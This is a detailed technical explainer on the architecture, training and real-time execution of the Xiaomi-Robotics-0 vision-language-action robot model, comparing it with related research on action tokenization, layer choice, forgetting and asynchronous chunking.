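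Developers shorten the sequence of action tokens by compressing the chunk with a program such as FAST. According to *NAT* (2026), which introduces a newer compression method, the FAST+ version uses 6 to 73 tokens per chunk, averaging 38.8. The software can't decode any action until it has all the tokens for the chunk. If Xiaomi's VLM had to generate 39 tokens, loading its weights once for each would take about a third of a second in total on the RTX 4090, four times as long as the whole model takes now.

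Models that output FAST tokens are also less accurate in most comparisons. *StarVLA-α* (2026) attached all four designs to the same VLM, and the three that output continuous numbers beat the FAST design on nearly all benchmarks. In *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026), models with FAST tokens averaged about 91% to 93% on LIBERO, and models with regression averaged about 96% to 97%. Cai and colleagues' tables include two versions of π0, a robot model from the US company Physical Intelligence. On SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, the flow-matching version succeeds 69.2% of the time and the FAST version 32.1%.

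Newer tokens have closed much of the gap in speed. *NAT* puts its tokens in time order, so the robot can begin to move before the model has finished the chunk. The first actions were ready after 19.0 milliseconds, compared with 42.0 for a flow-matching module on the same VLM. But adding that module raised average success by 12.2 percentage points. Most of the gain came from two of the simulated benchmarks, Meta-World and RoboCasa, while the difference on LIBERO was within the margin of error.

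The speed advantage would also be smaller with a VLM as large as Xiaomi's. *NAT* estimates that models with 3 to 5 billion parameters would take 45 to 101 milliseconds to produce the first four tokens. Xiaomi's model produces an entire chunk in 80 milliseconds, although the hardware may differ.

Regression is a more serious alternative. It takes one pass instead of five, and in *StarVLA-α* it performed about as well as both kinds of flow matching. But it is weak when two values are correct. A regression network trained with squared error would output 0, halfway between them. With the absolute error that *StarVLA* uses, every value from −0.6 to 0.6 has the same average error, so training doesn't favor the values that work.

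Regression's tendency to average different ways of doing a task apparently does little harm in simulated benchmarks. People can fold a towel in more ways, so the theoretical case for flow matching is stronger there, but Xiaomi didn't test regression on its towel or Lego tasks. Xiaomi did guard against averaging when it trained the VLM to predict actions directly. It had the VLM propose several candidate action chunks at once and corrected only the best one.

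### Which VLM layers to read

*TwinBrainVLA* (2026) distinguishes late fusion, in which the action module receives only the VLM's last hidden states, from deep fusion, in which the two networks interact layer by layer. Xiaomi-Robotics-0 uses deep fusion, but only with the VLM's last 16 layers. *HiFi-UMI* connects its action module to all 36 layers of the same VLM. MolmoAct2, a robot model examined in *From Recovery to Drop-off* (2026), also connects its action module to every layer of its own VLM, which likewise has 36 layers and a width of 2,560.

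Xiaomi published no experiments testing its choice of 16 layers, or its use of the last 16 rather than earlier or more widely spaced ones.

The usual argument for middle layers is that a language model's last layers specialize in choosing the next word, so they may discard spatial detail that a robot needs. *VLA-Adapter* (2025) supports this with tests on LIBERO's long tasks, where hidden states from middle layers worked better than those from deep layers, though all layers together generally beat any single one. *Contrastive Representation Regularization for Vision-Language-Action Models* also found a middle layer best when it compared layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It uses layer 18 of 28, equivalent to about layer 23 of Xiaomi's 36, which is near the lower end of the range that Xiaomi reads.

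*ABot-M0* found the opposite using Qwen3-VL-4B and a 16-layer diffusion transformer, a set-up much closer to Xiaomi's. Deep layers did better than intermediate ones, and combining several layers brought no significant gain.

*The Layer Mystery of VLA* (2026) helps explain the disagreement. It tested single layers and combinations of layers from three VLMs on two benchmarks, LIBERO and CALVIN, training each version three times. The best layer varied widely across VLMs and benchmarks. Of 54 ways of combining layers, 47 did worse than the best single layer.

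That result is weaker evidence against Xiaomi's design than it seems, because a developer learns which single layer is best only after training and testing a model for each. The deepest layer gave results an average of 17.89 percentage points worse than the best one. Reading many layers protects against choosing a poor one, and *VLA-Adapter* also notes that using all layers saves the time spent looking for the right one.

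*The Layer Mystery of VLA* also proposes choosing a layer by its InfoNCE score, which needs no robot trials and tracked later success more consistently than the three other measures tested. Picking the highest-scoring layer came within 3.71 points of the best layer on average, and took 9 to 33 times less computation than training and testing a model for every layer.

None of these experiments settles the question for Xiaomi-Robotics-0. *The Layer Mystery of VLA* kept the VLMs' weights fixed, and its combinations may have worked differently from attention to a separate cache in every layer. Xiaomi had already trained its VLM to predict actions before attaching the action module. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, this kind of training steers the VLM towards features that help with actions. The last layers should benefit, because the VLM predicts those actions from its final output. That would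 make the last 16 layers a more sensible choice for Xiaomi than for someone starting from an unmodified VLM.

Training on actions can also damage a VLM. *From Recovery to Drop-off* compared MolmoAct2 with the VLM it came from and found that information about depth (distance from the camera) was harder to extract from the late layers after action training. A robot gripping the edge of a towel needs to know how far away the edge is. It is unknown whether Xiaomi's VLM lost depth information in the same way.

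The choice of layers also affects the VLM's running time. Because Xiaomi's module reads up to layer 36, almost all of the VLM has to run for every chunk. A module that read layers 11 to 26 would be just as deep, and the software could skip the VLM's last ten layers. *SmolVLA* similarly discards the upper layers before training. In its tests, keeping only the first layers worked better than keeping every second layer, which worked better than using a smaller VLM. Someone adapting Xiaomi's model could try the same, but would have to retrain the action module, whose weights fit the layers it reads now.

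The successor's action module has one layer for each of the VLM's, so Xiaomi no longer has to choose.

### From numbers to motor commands

After the fifth pass, the module outputs a table of unitless numbers. Robots differ in how many joints they have and how they accept commands, so the software has to select the numbers that apply to a particular robot and convert them into physical units.

The model uses one action format for many robots, and an action mask selects the entries that a given robot has. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* reports that in the successor's training, all robots share one action vector and the loss leaves out the entries that a robot lacks. If the vector has room for two arms, a recording from a one-armed robot would train only half of the arm entries. The other entries still begin as noise when the model generates a chunk, and the software must ignore the results because that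 robot's data didn't train the module to predict them.

The alternative is a separate output layer for each robot. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) found that sharing worked slightly better. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, average success was 78.5% with separate layers and 80.5% with a fully unified format. On LIBERO-Plus, a harder version of LIBERO, the averages were 81.1% and 82.6%, respectively.

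Decoding then reverses the scaling applied to the training data. Joint angles and gripper openings have different ranges, so developers usually rescale them to similar ranges before training. *HiFi-UMI*, for example, does this with statistics from its training data. If the rescaling mapped a joint's recorded movements from between −0.5 and 0.5 radians to between −1 and 1, an output of 0.6 means 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. With statistics from another robot, the same output could mean a movement twice as large, and the arm would miss the towel even though the model ran without an error message.

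The numbers may also describe changes rather than absolute positions. In the successor, arm actions give the pose of the gripper, meaning its position and orientation, relative to its pose at the start of the chunk. If $T_t$ is the starting pose and $\hat{T}_{t+i}$ the target pose $i$ steps later, both written as matrices relative to the robot's base, then

$$a_{t+i} = T_t^{-1}\, \hat{T}_{t+i}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat{T}_{t+i} = T_t\, a_{t+i}$$

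The software has to use the starting pose for every step in the chunk, because using the gripper's latest pose would add movement the gripper had already made. Other models define actions differently. *ABot-M0*, for example, converts all its training data to changes in the gripper's pose and fills in the missing second arm for one-armed robots.

A robot that takes joint commands then needs inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that put the gripper in the target pose. The robot's own controller drives the motors towards those angles until the next command arrives.

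## Training the two parts

Xiaomi trains the model in three stages, and both networks learn at the same time only in the last.

| Stage | Data | VLM | Action module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, step 1 | Vision-language samples and robot recordings, in a ratio of 1:6 | Learns text answers and actions | Not yet added |
| Pre-training, step 2 | All robot recordings | Frozen | Learns from scratch by flow matching |
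| Post-training | Recordings from the target robot only | Learns by flow matching | Continues by flow matching |

### The data

The robot recordings total about 200 million time steps and include Xiaomi's 738 hours of Lego and towel demonstrations, so the model has already trained on both real-robot tasks before post-training begins. A laboratory that adapts the model to its own robot and task doesn't have this advantage.

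The vision-language data consist of more than 80 million samples of four kinds: finding a named object in a picture, answering questions, writing captions, and reasoning about physical tasks, such as planning the next step. Some samples come from general collections, and Xiaomi made others from robot recordings because a wrist camera's view of a gripper looks little like a photograph from the web. Other models produced or checked many of the labels. To locate objects, for example, Xiaomi compared the output of three detection systems, which removes mistakes that only one system makes but not those that all three share.

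Pre-training took 40,000 steps of 32,768 samples each, or about 1.3 billion in all. Cai and colleagues don't say how many steps went to each of the two stages. If all of them went to the first stage, the VLM would have gone through the vision-language data about 2.3 times and the robot data about 5.6 times.

### Proposing several chunks and correcting one

On vision-language samples, the VLM learns to predict the next token of the answer. On robot samples, it receives the images, the instruction and the proprioceptive state, followed by one learned "action token" for each time step and a final "score token". It predicts $N$ alternative actions from each action token, so a single pass produces $N$ complete action chunks, and it predicts a score for each chunk from the score token.

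*Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called Choice Policies, for humanoid robots that load a dishwasher and wipe a whiteboard. Like flow matching, it addresses the problem that people do the same job in different ways.

Suppose a Lego tower stands between the gripper and a brick. In half of the recordings, the operator steers 10 cm to the left of the tower (−10), and in the other half 10 cm to the right (+10). As with the two approaches to a towel, a network that averages the two paths will output 0, which sends the gripper into the tower.

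Now the network proposes two positions, which start at −2 and +3 cm. When a recording goes left, the proposals are 8 and 13 cm away. Training corrects only the nearer one, moving it towards −10. When a recording goes right, the second proposal is nearer and moves towards +10. After many recordings, one proposal has settled on each route, and neither leads into the tower.

*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* writes out the loss for this method. If $\hat{a}^k$ is the $k$-th proposed chunk, $\hat{s}_k$ its score and $a$ the recorded chunk, then

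$$L = \min_k \|\hat{a}^k - a\|_1 + \sum_{k=1}^{N} \left( \hat{s}_k - \|\hat{a}^k - a\|_1 \right)^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences. The first term corrects only the best proposal. The second trains every score to predict how far its proposal will be from the recording, so a low score is good. If 70% of operators went left, the left-hand proposal would be 0 cm away in 70% of cases and 20 cm away in the rest, for an average of 6. The right-hand proposal would average 14. A robot that picked the lowest score would take the more common route.

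Qi and colleagues compared ways of using the proposals on a robot that had to pick up a plate, pass it from one hand to the other and insert it into a dish rack. The network proposed five chunks at a time. Choosing by score led to 7 successful insertions in 10 trials, choosing at random led to 3, and averaging the five proposals led to none. Ordinary regression and a diffusion model each led to 5. With so few trials, the advantage of choosing by score over regression and diffusion could easily be luck, but its advantage over averaging is unlikely to be.

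A weakness of this method is that it never corrects a proposal that is never the nearest. If the second proposal in the Lego example had started at +40, the first would have been nearer to both routes, and training would have pulled it back and forth between them.

This matters less for Xiaomi than for a robot that carries out the proposals, because the finished model takes its movements from the action module. Step 1 affects the finished model only through the VLM's weights. The action tokens attend to the keys and values of the images and the instruction, so training on actions changes how the VLM computes those keys and values. The action module later uses the same ones. Because the state, action and score tokens come last in the sequence, Xiaomi can drop them after step 1 without changing those keys and values.

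### Freezing the VLM and unfreezing it

During training, the software computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed. It works backwards from the output, so gradients from the action module's error pass through attention into the VLM unless something stops them. In step 2 the action module starts with random weights, so its early gradients contain little useful information about how the VLM should change, and they could damage what the VLM has already learned. Freezing the VLM prevents this and saves computation, since the software needs no gradients for 4.4 billion of the parameters.

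The disadvantage of freezing the VLM is that it can't adapt to what the action module needs. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence froze a VLM that had never been trained on robot data and trained only an action module. The resulting robot scored 0% at folding shirts. Xiaomi's VLM had learned to predict actions before Xiaomi froze it, so this result supports doing step 1 first. Xiaomi didn't publish a comparison with a version of step 2 in which the VLM keeps learning.

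In post-training, Xiaomi unfreezes the whole model and continues with flow matching on the target robot's recordings alone, without vision-language data. For a robot that moves while the model computes, Xiaomi also changes the action module's inputs and attention mask. Each step uses 2,048 samples, for a total of 82 million samples for the Lego task and 164 million for the towel task. If the recordings have 30 time steps per second, training goes through the Lego data about twice and the towel data nearly four times.

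### How much the VLM forgets

A network that learns a new task often loses earlier abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To measure this loss, Cai and colleagues gave the VLM ten sets of questions about images after pre-training and compared its scores with those of the original Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct.

| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Original Qwen | Xiaomi | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
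| ERQA | Physical scenes and robot tasks | 400 | 40.0 | 40.8 | +0.8 |
| SEED-Bench | Image details and spatial relations | 14,233 | 78.8 | 78.6 | −0.2 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 9,000 | 89.7 | 88.5 | −1.2 |
| AI2D | Scientific diagrams | 3,088 | 81.6 | 78.7 | −2.9 |
| MMBench | General abilities | 4,329 | 88.7 | 84.4 | −4.3 |
| MME | Perception and cognition | 2,374 | 87.1 | 81.8 | −5.3 |
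| MMMU | Expert knowledge in many fields | 900 | 51.7 | 46.2 | −5.5 |
| TextVQA | Text in photographs | 1,731 | 78.0 | 72.0 | −6.0 |
| ScienceQA | Science questions | 2,017 | 92.7 | 79.4 | −13.3 |
| ChartQA | Charts | 2,500 | 76.8 | 59.2 | −17.6 |

A version that Xiaomi pre-trained without vision-language data scored zero on all ten.

Xiaomi's project page states that the pre-trained model "matches the performance" of the original. This is fair for the first three benchmarks in the table but wrong for the last few. The average falls from 76.5 to 71.0, and on ChartQA the model gets about 440 more questions wrong than the original. The technical report's discussion of the results is more careful, describing the model as trailing slightly on most general benchmarks, but "slightly" understates losses of 13 or 18 points.

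The model gained three questions out of 400 on ERQA, the closest of the ten benchmarks to a robot's work. Cai and colleagues suggest that the gain comes from the vision-language samples made from robot recordings, but a difference this small is well within chance. It is safer to conclude that the model did not get measurably worse on ERQA.

The losses are largest for charts, science questions and printed text, which a robot doesn't need to understand to fold towels. The reason isn't clear from the test. The technical report shows the model failing at numerical reasoning on dense charts, and sometimes answering a counting question with a word instead of a digit. Xiaomi's own vision-language data may be partly responsible too. To find out, Xiaomi would have to train Qwen's model on those data without any robot recordings and run the same test.

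POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. A score of zero therefore means that the model no longer produces a usable answer, though it may still recognize the object. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a review, describes "spurious forgetting", in which training on actions breaks the link between images and words until a model can't describe the scene. Xiaomi's test can't distinguish a broken link from lost knowledge, but it does show that the VLM needs vision-language data to remain able to answer at all.

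Mixing vision-language data into training doesn't always preserve a model's abilities. *TwinBrainVLA* reports a similar experiment with the same Qwen model. Training on robot data alone cut the model's POPE score from 88.87% to 0.04%, much as in Xiaomi's test, but its abilities still declined steeply when half of the training data were general questions about images. Only one-seventh of Xiaomi's mixture was vision-language data, so a larger share can't explain its better result. The reason may be the size and variety of Xiaomi's collection, or that no flow-matching gradients reached its VLM during pre-training, but no published experiment distinguishes between these explanations.

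### What post-training may undo

Xiaomi ran the question-answering test after pre-training. Post-training then changes the VLM's weights using only robot data, the same kind of data used to train the version that scored zeros, though it uses at most an eighth as many samples as pre-training. Nobody has published question-answering scores for the towel, Lego or simulation models. Repeating the test after post-training would show whether a robot that can fold towels can also answer questions about them.

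π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0, was also trained on vision-language data, but it still lost much of its original VLM's ability to answer questions about images. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) measured a score of 8.2% on a general set of such questions, compared with 53.8% for the VLM. In Xiaomi's test, π0.5 scored zero on four of the ten benchmarks.

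Aissi and colleagues also found a way to repair much of the damage without retraining either model. They subtract the VLM's original weights from the robot model's, break the result into components, and learn how much of each component to keep. With π0.5, this brought the question-answering score back to 48.7%. The robot's success rates on three LIBERO task sets were 88% to 93%, compared with 88% to 96% before. Averaging the two sets of weights instead made the robot fail every task. They tested the method only on models built from a different VLM, PaliGemma. Others could try it on Xiaomi-Robotics-0, since Qwen's original weights and Xiaomi's are both public.

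Preventing the loss may be easier. One option is to keep some vision-language data in post-training. Another is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices beside them. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work in which LoRA avoided most of the loss seen with full training, and its own findings are consistent with that.

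Losing the ability to answer questions is different from losing earlier robot skills, which seems to be a less serious problem. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds that such models remain good at old tasks when they learn new ones.

### Whether the robot uses what the VLM knows

Even a perfect benchmark score after post-training would not show whether the action module uses any of the VLM's knowledge, because the benchmarks test text output, which the action module never receives. The VLM could correctly name a corkscrew in a picture, yet when told to pick up the corkscrew, the robot could still reach for the spoon that it picked up in most of its training recordings.

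Driess and colleagues describe a failure of this kind. When told to put a spoon in a bin, a robot running π0 ignored the instruction and grasped a piece of trash. They also ran the kind of test that would settle whether knowledge passes from text and pictures into movement in Xiaomi's model. A mobile robot had to move objects from a kitchen counter into a drawer, and those objects were absent from its robot data. Training on vision-language data was particularly important for picking the right objects, so some knowledge did transfer in that model. Xiaomi's towel and Lego tasks can't show this because the instruction matters so little in them.

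*TwinBrainVLA* adds some evidence from simulation that keeping the VLM's original knowledge intact helps. It uses two copies of the VLM, one frozen and one trained on robot data, and the trained copy can attend to the frozen copy's keys and values. On SimplerEnv's WidowX tasks, the robot succeeded 64.5% of the time with this design, compared with 58.8% when both copies were trained. However, a second VLM has to run for every chunk, which is hard to accept in a model that already needs 80 milliseconds.

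However, better scores on general benchmarks don't reliably make a better robot. *VLM4VLA* (2026) trained nine open VLMs for robot control and found that their relative performance varied inconsistently across tasks. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) studied systems in which a VLM gives written commands to a separate robot model. In these systems, three sizes of Google's Gemini performed about equally well when allowed to reason before answering, although the largest scores higher on the usual benchmarks. So the 17.6-point drop on ChartQA may not make Xiaomi's robot any worse, and the tie on ERQA doesn't guarantee that the robot benefits.

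### Blocking the action loss instead

Xiaomi protects the VLM by training the two parts at different times. Driess and colleagues train them at the same time but block the gradients between them, a technique they call knowledge insulation. The VLM learns from vision-language data and from actions written as FAST tokens. Meanwhile the action module learns by flow matching and attends to the VLM's keys and values as usual. In the attention formula, each of the VLM's keys and values is wrapped in a stop-gradient operator:

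$$k_j \rightarrow \text{sg}(k_j), \qquad v_j \rightarrow \text{sg}(v_j)$$

The stop-gradient operator leaves values unchanged when the model computes its output, but the software treats them as constants when it computes gradients. The action module's error therefore can't alter the VLM's weights. Driess and colleagues point out that this makes sense only if the VLM also learns to predict actions in some other way. Their model uses FAST tokens for this, and Xiaomi's uses Choice Policies.

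On a table-clearing task, π0, which learns from the flow-matching loss alone, needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the insulated model to reach similar performance. Producing both kinds of action output increased the computation needed for training by about 20%, but the faster learning more than made up for this. Robots also followed instructions better with the insulated model than with π0. The difference was smaller on a set of real tabletop tasks from the DROID project, where the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. When the training included vision-language data, a model without the gradient block could also follow instructions well, so the effects of the block and the data partly overlap.

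*What Transfers in Robot Learning?* calls this the clearest controlled result on the subject, while noting that the evidence on whether web knowledge survives is thin. Later experiments have made the case for blocking weaker. The *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares four ways of training the same model for 70,000 steps, using average progress on five real-robot tasks:

| Training method | Task progress |
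|---|---|
| Action loss also trains the VLM | 57.0% |
| Blocked at first, then allowed through | 49.6% |
| Flow matching only | 36.6% |
| Blocked throughout | 31.9% |

The blocked model was marginally the best at answering questions about images but the worst at every robot task, which suggests that question-answering scores are a poor way to judge a robot model. Its action module learned slowly and still didn't fit the data well by the end of training, so longer training might have narrowed the gap on robot tasks.

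In *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026) explain part of the disagreement. They independently varied whether the VLM learned to predict action tokens and whether the action module's gradients reached it. Their main model drives a car and combines a smaller Qwen3-VL with a flow-matching module. They measured its error by comparing its predicted paths with recorded ones. Blocking the gradients made little difference as long as the VLM learned to predict action tokens. Without that training, letting the gradients through cut the error by about a quarter. The same pattern appeared when they trained the VLM alone first, as Xiaomi does.

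Letting the gradients through helped more clearly when the model drove in a simulator, where each mistake affects what the car sees next. With both parts training together from the start, the car got about 17% further along its route with action tokens and 40% further without them. Robot arms also did better in both cases. Hancock and colleagues conclude that blocking the gradients is "a conditional choice, not a default".

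Developers working with parts much like Xiaomi's have differed on whether to let gradients pass between the two. *LabVLA* (2026) describes a model for scientific laboratories that joins the same Qwen model to a diffusion transformer and blocks the gradients to protect the VLM's understanding of instructions and rare instruments. The model in *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) has a Choice Policies branch like Xiaomi's but lets the gradients through. The successor to Xiaomi-Robotics-0 also trains both parts together.

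Xiaomi-Robotics-0 uses both approaches in turn, blocking all action-module gradients from the VLM in pre-training and letting them all through in post-training. By then the action module's weights are no longer random, so its gradients should do less harm than they would have at the start. In the Wall-OSS experiment, the method closest to this sequence came second. But the Wall-OSS developers kept text and image data in the mixture when they let the gradients through, whereas Xiaomi removes such data at that point. Adding some of it back is probably the easiest safeguard to try first when post-training the model on a new robot.

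## Moving the robot while the model computes

The model takes 80 milliseconds to compute on an RTX 4090, and the robot saves time by moving during the computation. But Xiaomi found that the standard way of joining consecutive action chunks made the robot slow to correct its mistakes.

### The cost of waiting

At 33 milliseconds per step, computing a chunk takes as long as 2.4 steps. The software sends commands only at whole steps, so it has to allow 3 steps for the computation.

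Under synchronous execution, the time lost to waiting depends on $T_e$, the number of steps the robot carries out from each chunk. Xiaomi hasn't published the value it used on the real robot. If it were 10, the robot would move for 333 milliseconds and wait for 80, so it would be idle for this share of the time:

$$\frac{80}{333 + 80} \approx 19\%$$

Carrying out all 30 steps would cut the idle share to 7%, but the last movements would then rely on older images.

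*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that pausing also changes the robot's dynamics, which creates a mismatch with the training data. An operator steering the arms to record that data doesn't stop three times a second, as the robot does when it waits for the model.

The robot receives commands, and the software lines up its sensor readings, at 30 steps per second. The model runs less often, since it can produce at most 12.5 chunks per second. If a new computation starts every 10 steps, the model runs three times a second, and the graphics card is idle about three-quarters of the time.

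### Joining two chunks

The table shows one handover from chunk A to chunk B under asynchronous execution, again with $T_e = 10$. Each chunk's steps are numbered from 0 to 29.

| Time | Robot carries out | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Step 10 of A | Receives new images, the robot's state, and steps 10, 11 and 12 of A |
| 33 ms | Step 11 of A | Computes |
| 67 ms | Step 12 of A | Computes, and finishes at 80 ms |
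| 100 ms | Step 3 of B | Idle |
| 133–300 ms | Steps 4 to 9 of B | Idle |
| 333 ms | Step 10 of B | Receives new images, the state, and steps 10, 11 and 12 of B |

Chunk B covers one second, starting when the new images are taken, so the robot is still following A during B's steps 0, 1 and 2. A's actions for those three steps are the action prefix. The model receives them as the start of B and generates only the rest. The robot begins B at step 3 because the earlier steps have already passed.

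The prefix has to last at least as long as the computation. If the model received only steps 10 and 11 of A, it would generate its own step 2 for B and continue from there in step 3. But the robot would have carried out step 12 of A while the model was computing. If that step led somewhere else, the arm would jerk when it switched to step 3 of B.

A longer prefix leaves time for an occasional slow computation, but it delays the first action that can respond to the new images. The survey *Physical AI* recommends checking at every handover that the stored actions cover the actual delay. Black, Galliker and Levine's software records recent delays and plans for the longest.

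Xiaomi trained its model with prefixes of 0 to 6 steps, so the model can handle delays of up to 200 milliseconds. A somewhat slower graphics card would still be fast enough, but a much larger VLM might not be. *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)* (2026) measured a robot model with an 8-billion-parameter VLM on the same type of card. The VLM took 193 milliseconds, and preparing the images and generating the actions took another 50. At 30 steps per second, this total of 243 milliseconds would require a prefix of 8 steps.

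Continuous motion doesn't by itself make the robot react much faster. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *VLASH*, work out the longest possible time between a change in the scene and the first action that takes it into account. Suppose a towel slips just after the cameras have taken their pictures. A synchronous robot finishes the current computation, carries out the resulting actions and computes again. If $L$ is the inference latency and $D$ the duration of the actions, this takes

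$$D + 2L = 333 + 2 \times 80 = 493 \text{ ms}$$

With the schedule in the table, the robot takes new pictures up to 333 milliseconds after the slip and acts on them 100 milliseconds later, so it can take up to 433 milliseconds to react. To react much faster, the robot has to run the model more often. If each computation started as soon as the previous one ended, the worst case would be $2L$, or 160 milliseconds, plus a short wait for the next whole step.

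### Real-time chunking

The simplest asynchronous method gives the model no prefix and switches to the new chunk as soon as it is ready, so the arm jerks whenever the two chunks follow different plans. Averaging the chunks reduces the jerk but can produce a movement that fits neither plan.

Black, Galliker and Levine proposed real-time chunking, which works with an already trained flow-matching model. The method fixes the actions in the new chunk that the robot will certainly carry out, and the model fills in the rest to fit them, like completing a photograph with a missing part.

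At each flow-matching step, the software estimates the finished chunk $\hat{a}$ from the noisy chunk $a^\tau$ and the velocity $v_\theta$. It compares the estimate with the old plan $y$, and adds a correction to the velocity that moves the estimate closer to the plan:

$$\hat{a} = a^\tau + (1-\tau)\,v_\theta, \qquad v' = v_\theta + g(\tau)\,(y - \hat{a})^\top \operatorname{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat{a}}{\partial a^\tau}$$

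Here $g(\tau)$ sets the strength of the correction, and $W$ holds a weight for each time step. For a 30-step chunk with a delay of 3 steps and 10 steps per cycle, steps 0 to 2 have a weight of 1. The weight is 0.86 at step 3, 0.19 at step 11 and almost 0 at step 19. The last ten steps lie beyond the end of the old chunk and have a weight of 0. The new chunk therefore follows the old one closely at first and can differ more later.

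Real-time chunking was tested with π0.5 on six tasks with a two-armed robot, including folding clothes, plugging in network cables and lighting a candle with a match. The 480 trials took 28 hours of robot time. Real-time chunking had the highest throughput at every delay, and adding 200 milliseconds of artificial latency did not reduce it. Synchronous execution slowed down steadily as latency grew. Averaging overlapping chunks under added latency made the arms oscillate so strongly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Even with the pauses in synchronous execution subtracted, real-time chunking finished tasks sooner, which suggests that the robot also made fewer mistakes.

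The drawback is that computing the derivative in the formula requires backpropagating through the action network at every flow-matching step, which raised the model's latency from 76 to 97 milliseconds.

Black, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking*, moved this work into training. They pick a random delay $d$ for each training example and leave the first $d$ recorded actions free of noise. They also set the noise level of those actions to $\tau = 1$, which tells the network that they are finished. The remaining actions receive noise as usual, and only they count towards the error:

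$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i=d}^{T-1} \left\| v_{\theta,i} - (a_i - \varepsilon_i) \right\|^2$$

The network thus learns to continue a given movement, and the robot's software simply inserts the prefix.

On a robot that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, the training-time version had a total delay of 108 milliseconds, compared with 135 for the original method. The two methods had similar success rates and speeds, and both were faster than making the robot wait while the model computed. In simulated games of throwing, catching and balancing, the training-time version did better at delays of two steps or more and slightly worse at shorter ones.

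Training-time chunking is less flexible because the developer has to choose the range of delays in advance and the model can't use the part of the old plan that comes after the prefix. Xiaomi based its own method on it.

### When the model copies its own past

At 30 steps per second, consecutive actions are nearly identical. A hand moving at 20 centimetres per second covers less than 7 millimetres in one step. A model that receives three past actions can therefore predict the next few quite well by continuing the same movement, without using the images. Training rewards this shortcut because it gives a small error in most recordings.

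The shortcut fails when the robot has to change what it is doing. Cai and colleagues describe a typical case from their towel tests with training-time chunking. The robot flings a towel to flatten it, but sometimes grips several layers at once, so the towel stays crumpled. It should then let go and grasp again, but it often kept repeating the flinging motion.

Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) independently found the same problem. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, they show a robot that misses a bottle and carries on towards the bin with an empty gripper. Without the prefix, the model's planned movement responded to the missed grasp but was less smooth. Their robot folded 5 of 10 T-shirts with a prefix of four actions, averaging 309 seconds per attempt, and 8 of 10 with a prefix of one, averaging 237 seconds.

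A difference of three shirts could be luck, but the test changed only the prefix length and used the same trained model, and the result agrees with the bottle example. The model was a diffusion transformer without a large VLM, so the problem isn't limited to Xiaomi's architecture.

Allshire and colleagues recommend a shorter prefix as the simplest way to discourage copying. Their models take 17 to 38 milliseconds per chunk, so a one-step prefix is roughly long enough. Xiaomi's model needs three steps, so the company had to discourage copying another way.

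The problem seems to be worse on some tasks than others. Black, Ren and colleagues saw no loss of performance from their prefixes on the box and espresso tasks. Folding cloth may be worse because a failed attempt can leave the towel looking much as it did before, and the prefix then makes the model much more likely to repeat the same kind of attempt.

### Xiaomi's remedies

Xiaomi describes four changes to training-time chunking. The first is a gap between the prefix and the noisy actions in the position numbers that the attention mechanism uses. Xiaomi adds 10 to the position of every noisy action, so if the prefix occupies positions 2 to 4, the first noisy action has position 15 instead of 5. This helps the action module tell the finished actions in the prefix from the noisy ones still being generated.

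The second change is to the attention mask. The causal mask from pre-training would let even the last action in the chunk attend to the prefix. In post-training for asynchronous execution, Xiaomi therefore limits each action's attention to the previous $w$ time steps. The drawing below uses a prefix of three actions (P0 to P2) and $w = 2$. Xiaomi hasn't published its value of $w$.

| Action | Images and words | Sink | State | P0 | P1 | P2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
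|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ● | ● | ● | | ● | ● | ● | | | | |
| 4 | ● | ● | ● | | | ● | ● | ● | | | |
| 5 | ● | ● | ● | | | | ● | ● | ● | | |
| 6 | ● | ● | ● | | | | | ● | ● | ● | |
| 7 | ● | ● | ● | | | | | | ● | ● | ● |

The mask is called "Λ-shaped" because the full columns on the left and the diagonal band on the right resemble the two legs of the Greek letter Λ. Actions 3 and 4 can attend to the prefix, which helps them continue smoothly from it. From action 5 onwards, the module can't attend to the prefix directly and must rely more on the images, the instruction and the robot's state.

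The mask makes copying harder but doesn't rule it out, so Cai and colleagues put it a little too strongly when they write that the mask forces later actions to attend to these other signals. Information can still travel from one action to the next through the layers. With $w = 2$, action 4 takes in information from P2 in the first layer, and action 6 can take it from action 4 in the second. At this rate, information from the prefix could reach the last action of a 30-step chunk after 14 of the module's 16 layers.

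Third, Xiaomi gives more weight to training examples that the model gets wrong. During training, the model predicts a chunk, and the software raises the weight of the flow-matching error when the prediction's L1 distance from the recorded chunk is large. Suppose that in 95 of 100 examples, continuing the prefix gives an error of 1, and in the other five, where the operator lets go and grasps again, it gives an error of 10. If weights were proportional to these errors, the five examples would account for about a third of the total weight instead of a twentieth. Copying would then be a much less effective way to reduce the training loss. Xiaomi hasn't published the formula it uses.

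This re-weighting could also emphasize differences that don't matter. When a gripper can approach a towel from either side, the model may choose the left in an example where the operator chose the right. The prediction is good but far from the operator's action, so training gives that difference extra weight.

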